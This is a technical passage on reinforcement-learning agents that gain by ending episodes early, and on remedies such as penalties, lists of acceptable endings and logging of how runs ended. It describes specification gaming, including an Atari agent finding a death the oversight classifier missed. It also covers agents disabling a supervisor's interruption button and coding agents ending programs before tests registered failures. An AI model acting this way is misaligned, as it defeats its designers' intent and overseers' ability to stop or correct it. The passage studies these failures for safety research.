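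Learning agents found an early ending for themselves in the Atari game Road Runner, whereas people chose the ending in the CARLA case. The player controls a bird that earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote that chases it, and it loses a life if the Coyote touches it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) describes a known exploit in which the agent kills itself at a precise moment near the end of Level 1. The game then makes it repeat part of that level, where it earns more points than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. DeepMind includes this case in its catalogue of specification gaming, where a system meets the letter of its objective but not the intent.

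Saunders and colleagues tried to stop the agent from dying by having a person watch it play for 4.5 hours and block any action about to cost a life on Level 1. They then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions and let it take over. In an early version the death rate was very low at first, but after 16 million frames the agent found a new way to die. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, and the classifier presumably didn't recognise this position as dangerous. The researchers corrected mistakes in the training labels and retrained the classifier, which cut the rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 deaths per frame. The rate without oversight was 0.005.

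This agent learned to cause its own death because dying raised its score, and it found another way to die when the first stopped working. Losing a life doesn't necessarily end the game, and the agent died so that it could keep playing an easier level, whereas the falling robot gains because the fall ends its episode.

The difference affects when the code should end an episode. Some Atari set-ups, including the one Saunders and colleagues used for Space Invaders, end the learning episode whenever the agent loses a life. In Road Runner, that setting would hide the points from the repeated level, so dying would no longer seem worthwhile to the agent. It would change nothing for the paint robot, because its episode already ends with the fall.

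A high death rate alone doesn't show that an agent is exploiting anything. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents on Level 1 with a large penalty for each death and nobody blocking their actions. The penalty was larger than the best total an agent could earn, so an agent could never gain by dying, but some still got stuck at times in a policy of dying quickly. To call an early end an exploit, a researcher has to show that the score for ending was higher than the score for going on.

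### Rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Published reward functions can also be checked without training an agent. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studied ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for a run in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for a run in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total.

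They then asked how often a car could crash before the reward function preferred not driving at all. Let p be the proportion of trips that succeed, with the rest ending in a crash halfway. The reward function is indifferent between driving and parking when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a run. For example, suppose parking earns 0, a successful 10 km trip earns 100 and a crash costs 50. Then p is one third, and the car covers 10 km per crash on average: one full trip for every two that end after 5 km. Any car that crashes less often than that should drive.

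None of the nine reward functions required a car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. The strictest would rate a car as acceptable even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate such drivers do. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

These results show that a crash after some progress can be worth more than no trip at all. They don't show that a crash can be worth more than finishing, which is the comparison that matters for early ending. An agent that could drive the whole route safely would still do so. The danger arises when the agent drives badly and the penalty for a crash is too small to deter it. The same thing happens in the corridor example when *goal* earns partial credit and the penalty for a spill is small.

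Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the behaviour of the trained agents they reviewed, but they suggest that trial-and-error reward design could explain this. All eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had trained an agent, looked at what it did and adjusted the reward until the behaviour was satisfactory. A team that saw its car crash on purpose would have changed the reward, and the published paper would contain only the final version. The scarcity of published cases is therefore weak evidence that early ending is rare during development.

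The papers also leave out much of what a reader would need in order to check. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues got the rest from the researchers.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that coding agents had ended their programs before the tests could register a failure.

### An audit of agents trained on formulas

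In these cases, the score did not come from a temporal formula. Bacchiani's audit, published in September 2026, comes closest to testing that condition. It compares agents trained on three rewards: the environment's own reward, a single reward at the end if the trace satisfies the formula, and that same reward with shaping for progress. The environments are small enough to calculate the optimal policy exactly, so Bacchiani can tell whether a learner has found it. For each clause, the audit measures the share of successful runs in which the clause had no effect on whether the run satisfied the formula.

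The clearest result comes from FrozenLake, where an agent can reach the goal either by a path that triggers the reset rule or by one that avoids it. Bacchiani trained 50 agents on each reward and compared each successful one with others that performed equally well. Agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula avoided the reset rule more often than the comparison agents, by 0.237 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents with the shaped reward avoided it less often, by 0.165. Agents trained on the environment's own reward showed no clear difference.

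So the choice of reward affected whether an agent satisfied a rule by obeying it or by avoiding the condition that triggers it. The agents that avoided the trigger weren't exploiting the reward, because both paths score the same, whereas the falling robot's choice does raise its score.

In one of Bacchiani's environments, a published test called Safe Interruptibility, the agent may try to prevent an early ending rather than cause one. A supervisor may interrupt the agent before it reaches the goal, and pressing a button disables the interruption. Of 50 agents trained on the task reward alone, 47 pressed the button. All the agents trained on the formula *F goal ∧ G ¬button_pressed* left it alone. They satisfied the formula with probability 0.5, the highest possible value, presumably because the supervisor interrupts the other half of the runs. Under the ordinary finite reading, those interrupted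 runs count as failures even though the agent could not have avoided failing.

All episodes in Bacchiani's audit have the same fixed length, so no agent could have learned to end one early. In the ordinary version of FrozenLake, falling into a hole ends the episode, but in the audit the trace continues to the horizon.

Bacchiani also examined 173 published task specifications, 149 from the DeepLTL project and 24 from work on reward machines, which are automata that give out rewards. The aim was to see whether a researcher could test a clause's influence in the obvious way, by weakening the clause, retraining the agent and comparing the results. The formulas contained 4,526 places where such a change could be made, but only 631 passed the basic checks. In 3,482 places the change collided with another one, so the comparison would not isolate a single clause. This part of the audit involved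 no training, so its results are not evidence that agents exploit the formulas.

### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published controlled experiment in which an agent trained on a finite-trace formula learns to end its episode early. For such formulas, the claim that agents will exploit early ending rests on argument and analogy. The argument is strong, because the satisfaction probabilities for a given environment follow from the definitions, and a learner that maximises them will end the episode in whichever way gives the highest probability. But it doesn't show how often real environments let an agent gain by ending early, or how often a learner finds a way to do so.

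A theorem in Bacchiani's paper shows why a careless experiment could miss the effect. If some policy satisfies a strict formula with probability 1, that policy is also optimal for any weaker formula, so an agent trained on the weaker one may behave the same way. For example, if the paint robot never spills, crossing the corridor satisfies both *G ¬spill ∧ F goal* and *G ¬spill* with certainty. If the reward comes undiscounted at the end, a robot trained on *G ¬spill* alone has no reason to prefer falling, and the experimenter might see it deliver the paint and conclude that the exit is harmless.

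With a spill risk of 0.05 per step, the two policies are no longer tied. The experiment could train two groups of agents in the same corridor, with the stairwell unlabelled for one group and labelled *spill* for the other, and record episode lengths. If the first group learned to end their runs within a step or two and the second learned to cross, the label would be the cause of the difference. The environment would need about a dozen states, so a simple learning algorithm could handle it on an ordinary computer.

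## How can the incentive to end early be removed?

Giving the stairwell the label *spill* is enough to make the paint robot cross its corridor, but the designer has to think of the stairwell first. Other remedies change the formula, the verdict, the rewards or the environment. They differ in how much the designer has to foresee, and most cause new problems.

### Constraining the ending in the formula

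The simplest change is to require the robot to reach its goal. Under *¬spill U goal*, falling and parking both fail, and crossing succeeds with probability 0.60. However, a robot that refuses a hopeless crossing also fails, just like one that spills paint along the whole corridor. With a spill risk of 0.5 per step, a clean crossing has about one chance in a thousand, and a robot that maximizes its satisfaction probability will still attempt it. The formula also doesn't constrain what happens after the robot reaches the dock.

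A designer can instead forbid bad endings by defining *crash* to be true in every terminal state that the designer knows to be bad, and using the specification *G ¬(spill ∨ crash)*. Ending the episode in any of those states then violates the specification. But if the designer misses even one bad terminal state, ending there is still worth 1, compared with 0.60 for crossing, so the incentive to end early is as strong as before.

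The opposite approach is to list the acceptable endings:

G (last → goal ∨ timeout)

Here *last* is true only at the final step, and *timeout* is a proposition that the training code adds to the label when a run reaches its time limit. A fall ends in an empty label, so the rule is false. When the rule is combined with *G ¬spill*, crossing satisfies the specification with probability 0.60 and falling with probability 0, without the designer having to anticipate the stairwell.

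Listing good endings is safer than listing forbidden ones because omissions are easier to notice. If the designer forgets that the robot may also finish at a charging station, runs that end there count as failures, the robot learns to avoid the station, and the designer sees sensible behaviour scoring badly. If the designer leaves a bad ending off a list of forbidden ones, the score goes up when the robot finds it, and nothing prompts anyone to look for the mistake.

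Listing the good endings instead of the bad ones also makes it easier to catch the programming error that leaves the terminal state's label out of the trace. This error lets every crash pass if the specification lists bad endings, but if it lists good endings, every run fails, including the perfect ones, and the designer will find the error quickly.

The rule has some limits:

- A parked robot passes, because *timeout* is on the list. If only driving can spill the paint, parking is worth 1 and the robot parks. Taking *timeout* off the list leaves *G (last → goal)*, which fails the parked robot but also fails any run that the clock cut off too soon.
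- The rule can never become permanently false while the run continues, since the robot might still finish at the dock. The code therefore has to judge it after the last step.
- On an infinite trace *last* is false everywhere, so every infinite run satisfies the rule. A tool that applies ordinary LTL to padded episodes will lose the requirement without any warning.
- As with the patrol robot, *goal* has to be a proposition that a wreck at the dock can't make true.

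### Judging a run by what ended it

Under the list of good endings, a run that the technician switched off counts as the robot's failure. A designer can avoid this by recording why each run ended. Terminated runs then get the ordinary finite reading, while truncated runs stay undecided unless the steps before the cutoff already settle the formula. Unlike the weak view of a cut-off run, this rule excuses only runs that something other than the robot stopped.

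When a training run reaches the time limit undecided, the code gives no reward for a verdict and bootstraps from the value of the last state and its monitor state. Treating time limits this way takes little compute and seems to help with ordinary rewards too. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), bootstrapping at time-outs raised the total reward of walking robots by roughly 10 to 20 per cent on flat and rough terrain.

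Under the rule, *G ¬spill ∧ F goal* is false after a fall and undecided after a clean crossing that is interrupted, which is what most people would want. The rule changes nothing for *G ¬spill* alone, because the fall is a termination and the formula is true of its trace under the ordinary reading. The robot therefore can't escape an "eventually" by ending its run, but it can still end its run to keep an "always" true.

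Undecided runs can also bias the success rate measured in testing. Suppose again that the technician stops one crossing in four after its fifth step. Out of 1,000 attempts at the combined formula, about 449 deliver cleanly, 301 run their full length but spill, 57 spill before the technician arrives, and 193 are clean when the technician stops them. If the tester drops only the 193 undecided runs, the success rate is 449 out of 807, or 0.56. That is too low, because the tester still counts the interrupted runs that had already spilled. Dropping all 250 interrupted runs gives 449 out of 750, which is the correct 0.60. Dropping them all works only if the technician's choice of which runs to stop is unrelated to how the robot is driving.

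Some endings are hard to classify as truncations or terminations. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a method for training legged robots to cross obstacles, ends an episode when the robot comes within 2 metres of the edge of its patch of simulated ground. The robot causes this ending by walking there, but the rule exists because the ground runs out. If the ending counted as a truncation and the verdict were left undecided, a robot with a difficult obligation pending could walk towards the edge to avoid it. It seems safer to leave a run undecided only when the agent could not have caused the ending, as with a fixed clock or a random interruption, and to treat every other ending as a termination.

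Every part of the code must then use the same classification. Ansarifard and colleagues use a single component to define the end marker for the recorded data, the mapping to labels, the automaton and the training loss, so that these are always consistent about whether a run is complete. Their version has no class for undecided runs.

### Putting a price on the terminal state

A designer can also keep the formula unchanged and penalize bad endings. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) studied how large the penalty has to be. They consider undiscounted tasks that end when the agent reaches an absorbing state, some of which are unsafe. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state from every starting state.

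Their example has four states. From the start, one action leads straight to an unsafe state, and the other leads to a middle state, from which the next step reaches the goal. Each step on the path to the goal has a reward of −1, and there are no rewards after the episode ends. If entering the unsafe state also has a reward of −1, the agent goes there, because its total reward is −1 instead of −2. The agent prefers the goal when the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2.

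For the general case they propose the Minmax penalty:

min{Rmin, (Rmin − Rmax) · D/C}

- Rmin and Rmax are the lowest and highest rewards that the task can give for a step.
- D, the diameter, is the highest expected number of steps to an absorbing state, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end.
- C, the controllability, compares policies in pairs. For each pair, take the state from which their probabilities of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. It is 1 in a deterministic task and shrinks towards 0 as chance takes over from the agent's choices.

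The product (Rmin − Rmax) · D is the largest loss of ordinary rewards that the choice of a policy can cause. It is divided by C because a safer policy may lower the probability of a bad ending only slightly, and the penalty must still outweigh the ordinary rewards. In the chain, Rmin is −1, Rmax is 0, D is 2 and C is 1, so the formula correctly gives −2.

For a paint robot that never spills and receives −0.1 per step and 0.5 for reaching the dock, the formula gives a much larger penalty than necessary. Rmax is 0.4, the reward for the last step. With D = 10 and C = 1, the Minmax penalty is (−0.1 − 0.4) × 10 = −5. Crossing gives a total reward of −0.5, so any penalty below −0.5 would stop the robot from falling. The formula's penalty is ten times larger because it has to work for every assignment of rewards between −0.1 and 0.4.

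D and C are hard to estimate from experience, so the practical algorithm instead tracks the lowest and highest rewards and state values the agent has seen. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the code replaces the reward with the lowest state value minus the highest, or with the lowest reward if that is smaller. This amounts to assuming that C is 1.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the algorithm in a small grid with lava beside the start. The agent received −0.1 per step and +1 at the goal, and a random action replaced its choice a quarter of the time. Agents ended their episodes early in the lava when the fixed penalty was too small, and learned more slowly when it was too large. The learned penalty was a reasonable compromise, and it grew when the agent's actions became less reliable.

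In a harder task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and the first collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Three standard methods, two of them designed for constraints, learned to collect reward over short, risky runs that usually ended in a collision. Averaged over ten training runs, the same learner with the Minmax penalty collided far less often but earned a lower return. The other methods kept the reward of −1, so the comparison shows that −1 was too small a penalty here, but not that a learned penalty beats a well-chosen constant.

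The algorithm needs to be told which terminal states are unsafe, so it would do nothing about an unlabelled stairwell. A designer can get around this by combining the algorithm with the list of good endings and penalizing every terminal state not on the list.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) answers a similar question for discounted rewards. There an unsafe state repeats forever and costs the agent K at every step. After a wrong action, up to H steps may pass before the agent reaches the unsafe state, as when a robot is driving too fast to stop. In those steps it could earn as much as Rmax, whereas staying safe earns at least Rmin per step forever. Comparing the two sums shows that safe actions are better whenever

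K > (Rmax − Rmin)/γᴴ − Rmax

With the paint robot's rewards and γ = 0.99, K must exceed about 0.105 if the robot falls immediately and about 0.43 if it falls 50 steps later. The first number is just above the 0.1 that the robot loses for each step it stays alive. A bad ending must give a lower return than the robot could get by continuing, even in the worst case the rewards allow, and the penalty must be larger if it comes later because discounting shrinks it.

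Robotics researchers also set such penalties by hand. In *Two-Stage Learning of Highly Dynamic Motions with Rigid and Articulated Soft Quadrupeds* (2023), a four-legged robot learning to jump receives its whole reward at the end of the episode, and part of that reward depends on why the episode ended. If time ran out, the robot gets a bonus proportional to h, the height of its highest jump. If it fell or broke another limit, it loses q + m·h, where q and m are positive constants. Without q, a robot that fell before jumping would lose nothing.

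### Is every milder penalty unsafe?

According to the theorem in *ROSARL*, every optimal policy is safe if the reward for entering unsafe states is below the Minmax penalty, and every optimal policy is unsafe if it is above, in both cases whatever the task rewards are. If the second claim were true, a milder penalty could never make an optimal policy safe.

A task with one state and two exits refutes it. Let the safe exit have a reward of 0 and let the task rewards range from −1 to 0. Every policy ends after one step, so D is 1, and the two policies always end differently, so C is 1. The Minmax penalty is therefore −1. If the unsafe exit has a reward of −0.5, which is milder than the Minmax penalty, the agent still takes the safe exit because 0 is the higher reward.

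In this task, for every milder penalty, some assignment of rewards makes the optimal policy unsafe. For example, if the safe exit has a reward of −1 and the unsafe exit has a reward of −0.5, the agent takes the unsafe exit.

The chain example also contradicts the second half when transitions are random. Suppose each action at the start leads to the wrong state with probability p, and the agent stays in the middle state for another step with probability p. For p = 0.1, D is still 2 and C is 0.8, so the formula gives −2.5, but the expected totals show that the agent already prefers the safer action when the penalty is more negative than about −2.11. For p = 0.25, the formula gives −4, but about −2.33 is enough. The formula's penalty is therefore sufficient in these cases but larger than necessary.

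Later work no longer claims an exact formula for the Minmax penalty. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in a workshop poster also called *ROSARL*, define it as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task rewards. They give lower and upper bounds for it and state that estimating it accurately is NP-hard. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, keep the practical rule of setting the penalty to the difference between the lowest and highest estimated state values. The revision is good news for designers, since a penalty that hinders learning less may still be enough.

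### Keeping the episode going

If ending early shortens the trace, a designer might make every trace equally long. Padding short traces with a dead state does this formally, but its effect on the incentive depends on how the added steps are labeled. A simulator can also return a fallen robot to the start and continue the same episode until a fixed step.

A fixed episode length doesn't necessarily help the paint robot. Suppose that each episode lasts 50 steps and that only driving can spill the paint. A robot that spends the whole episode falling, returning to the start and falling again never spills anything, so it still satisfies *G ¬spill* with probability 1, as the parked robot does. A fixed length removes the advantage of having fewer positions only if the specification can be violated at the extra ones. It also takes more computing time, and a physical robot at the bottom of a stairwell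 can't return to the start by itself.

Continuing the episode after a violation is more useful than ending it, because the agent can't avoid the consequences by stopping early and the learner gathers data on what happens after a mistake. But many researchers end the episode at the first violation, so that the agent loses the rewards it would have collected.

### Ending the episode on purpose

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) provide a theoretical basis for this practice in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*. They start with a task that limits the total cost of violations and turn it into an ordinary task by ending the episode, with a termination reward rₑ, as soon as the agent exceeds the limit. They prove that the two tasks have the same optimal policy if rₑ is low enough.

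How small rₑ must be depends on the other rewards, because ending an episode deters an agent only if continuing is worth more to it than ending. Suppose that the paint robot never spills by accident but can tip its pot over, and that the designer ends the episode at any spill. This rule gives the robot a way to end the episode early that the environment didn't have. With the rewards used before, delivering the paint is worth −0.5, so if rₑ is 0, the robot's best choice is to tip the pot over on its first step. Delivery is the better choice only if rₑ is below −0.5. If delivering were worth more than 0, an rₑ of 0 would be enough.

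The method needs less experience because the learner never explores past a violation. For deterministic tasks in which the agent can't leave the forbidden states once it enters them, Sun and colleagues show that the worst-case loss during learning can shrink by a factor of at least |S|/(|S| − |S_c| + 1), where |S| is the number of states and |S_c| the number of forbidden ones. If half of 1,000 states are forbidden, the factor is about 2.

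Ending the episode at the first violation has a drawback that Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. In their test maze, an agent that started in the middle and moved at random stayed close to its starting point when touching lava ended the episode, but wandered much further when it didn't. The paint robot would have the same problem. At a spill risk of 20 per cent per step, only 11 per cent of its training runs would reach the dock if the first spill ended them, so it would get little practice near the end of the corridor. To address this, Sun and colleagues add a network that summarizes recent experience, an idea borrowed from agents that learn many tasks at once.

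A later method, *CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", ends an episode only with some probability when the robot violates a constraint. It needs very few changes to a standard learning algorithm, and a small four-legged robot learned to cross difficult terrain with it.

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) work out what such methods optimize. Each step has a continuation probability α, which is 1 for a clean step and falls as violations get worse. The learner multiplies both the step's reward and the discount factor by α, so a violation reduces the present reward and all later rewards. They assume that rewards are never negative. The table shows why this matters, using α = 0.5 for a violation and γ = 0.99.

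| Reward now | Value of the next state | Clean step | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.95 | 2.98 |
| −1 | −5 | −5.95 | −2.98 |

Halving the reward after a violation penalizes the agent only if rewards are positive. If rewards are negative, halving them benefits the agent, so it would violate the constraint at every opportunity.

Milosevic and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every reward adds that constant times the agent's survival probability to the objective, so the constant rewards survival. In their main experiment, which uses a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, the reward is 1 minus a measure of effort that never exceeds 1, so the humanoid always has an incentive to stay alive. One of their algorithms matched the best realism of an established method for producing natural gaits, and reached its own best result after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for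 the other method.

That algorithm uses "virtual termination", in which the learner stops crediting reward after a violation but the simulation continues. This helps a designer with a temporal formula, though the paper doesn't discuss it, because the trace keeps its full length and the agent can't shorten it by violating a constraint. But the approach doesn't guarantee against individual violations, and it can't enforce an exact limit on their number.

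### Rewards that are never negative

If ending is worth 0 and no step has a negative reward, an agent can't gain from ending early. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) uses such a reward, which is the product of two terms. The first is 1 while the robot stays close to a reference movement and 0 otherwise. The second lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the robot uses more energy, so wasting energy lowers a step's reward but never below 0.

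Some training code for legged robots uses a cruder method. It adds up the rewards and penalties for each step and replaces a negative total with zero. For the paint robot with −0.1 per step, the first nine steps then count as 0 and the last as 0.4. Crossing is worth 0.4 and falling is worth 0, so the robot no longer has an incentive to fall.

But clipping also removes penalties that the designer wanted. Suppose the penalty for a spill is 1. A step with a spill then totals −1.1, which the code replaces with 0, the same as for a clean step, so the robot no longer has any reason to avoid spills. A penalty can have its full effect only on steps whose other rewards are at least as large as the penalty, so a designer who clips has to make sure that ordinary good behaviour gets a reward well above zero. If the only reward is a 1 at the end for satisfying *G ¬spill*, no step has a negative reward,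 so clipping doesn't change the incentive to fall.

Discouraging an agent from ending the episode can also make it do too little. *Light-Loco-Parkour* ends the episode when the robot's torso touches anything. On the hardest terrain, such as stepping stones and balance beams, robots trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle, and a reward for following the commanded speed never got them across on its own. Other researchers add a reward for reaching a position, but this robot could not track its position. *Light-Loco-Parkour* instead added a bonus for any forward speed within a band around the command. In the corridor, a robot with a large penalty for falling may similarly stop well away from the stairwell, and the designer will then have to reward progress.

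Giving the reward only at the end can also encourage an agent to delay. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) gives a legged robot its task reward at the end of the episode and subtracts small penalties along the way, which are larger while it walks. Because of discounting, the robot gains by putting off the walking. With γ = 0.99, waiting 40 steps before setting off reduces the discounted penalties for the journey by a third, and the robot still collects the full final reward. The paper counters this with a further penalty for stalling.

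### Recording how runs ended

A designer who can't be sure that the incentive is gone can at least make its effects visible. Suppose that a half-trained paint robot crosses the corridor in half of its test runs and falls down the unlabelled stairwell in the other half, and that the tester records 1,000 runs:

| Cause of ending | Runs | Average length in steps | Runs satisfying G ¬spill |
|---|---|---|---|
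| Reached the dock | 500 | 10 | 299 |
| Terminal state with an empty label | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Time limit | 0 | – | 0 |
| All runs | 1,000 | 5.5 | 799 |

The bottom row alone looks like progress, because this robot scores 0.80 and one that always crosses scores 0.60. The second row shows where the improvement came from. To produce that row, the code must log which terminal state ended each run, because the stairwell's label is empty.

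Average episode length is a useful warning even without the other columns. Nangue Tasse and colleagues used it this way. The failure rates showed that agents trained with the standard methods often collided, and their short episodes suggested that they had learned to collect reward quickly and crash, rather than learned nothing.

A report should include violations both per step and per completed task, since totals per episode favour short runs. It should also include the number of undecided runs, because a parked robot may produce only undecided runs. Stating the conditions that end an episode takes only another sentence or two.

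The table compares how the remedies handle two exploits: ending a run to keep an "always" requirement true, and ending it before an "eventually" requirement is met when the scoring would excuse the failure.

| Remedy | Ending to keep an "always" true | Ending to escape an "eventually" | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require an achievement, as in *¬spill U goal* | stops it until the goal, not afterwards | stops it if the code judges the last step | refusing a hopeless task counts as failure |
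| Forbid labelled crashes | stops it for crashes on the list | stops it for crashes on the list | one forgotten ending restores the incentive |
| List acceptable endings | stops it, but a parked robot passes if time limits are on the list | stops it if the code judges the last step | needs a label for each good ending, and fails silently on infinite traces |
| Verdict by cause of ending | no effect | stops it for terminations | the code must record causes, and undecided runs need a separate count |
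| Penalty on bad terminal states | stops it if the penalty is large enough and covers the ending | same | slower learning and timid agents |
| Fixed episode length | works only if the extra steps can break the formula | no effect alone | computing time, and a simulator that can continue after a crash |
| Ending the episode at a violation | no effect on other exits, and adds a new one | no effect | deters only if continuing is worth more than ending |
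| Clipping negative rewards | no effect on a reward for the formula | no effect on a reward for the formula | weakens or removes penalties for violations |
| Reporting lengths and causes | reveals it | reveals it | extra logging |
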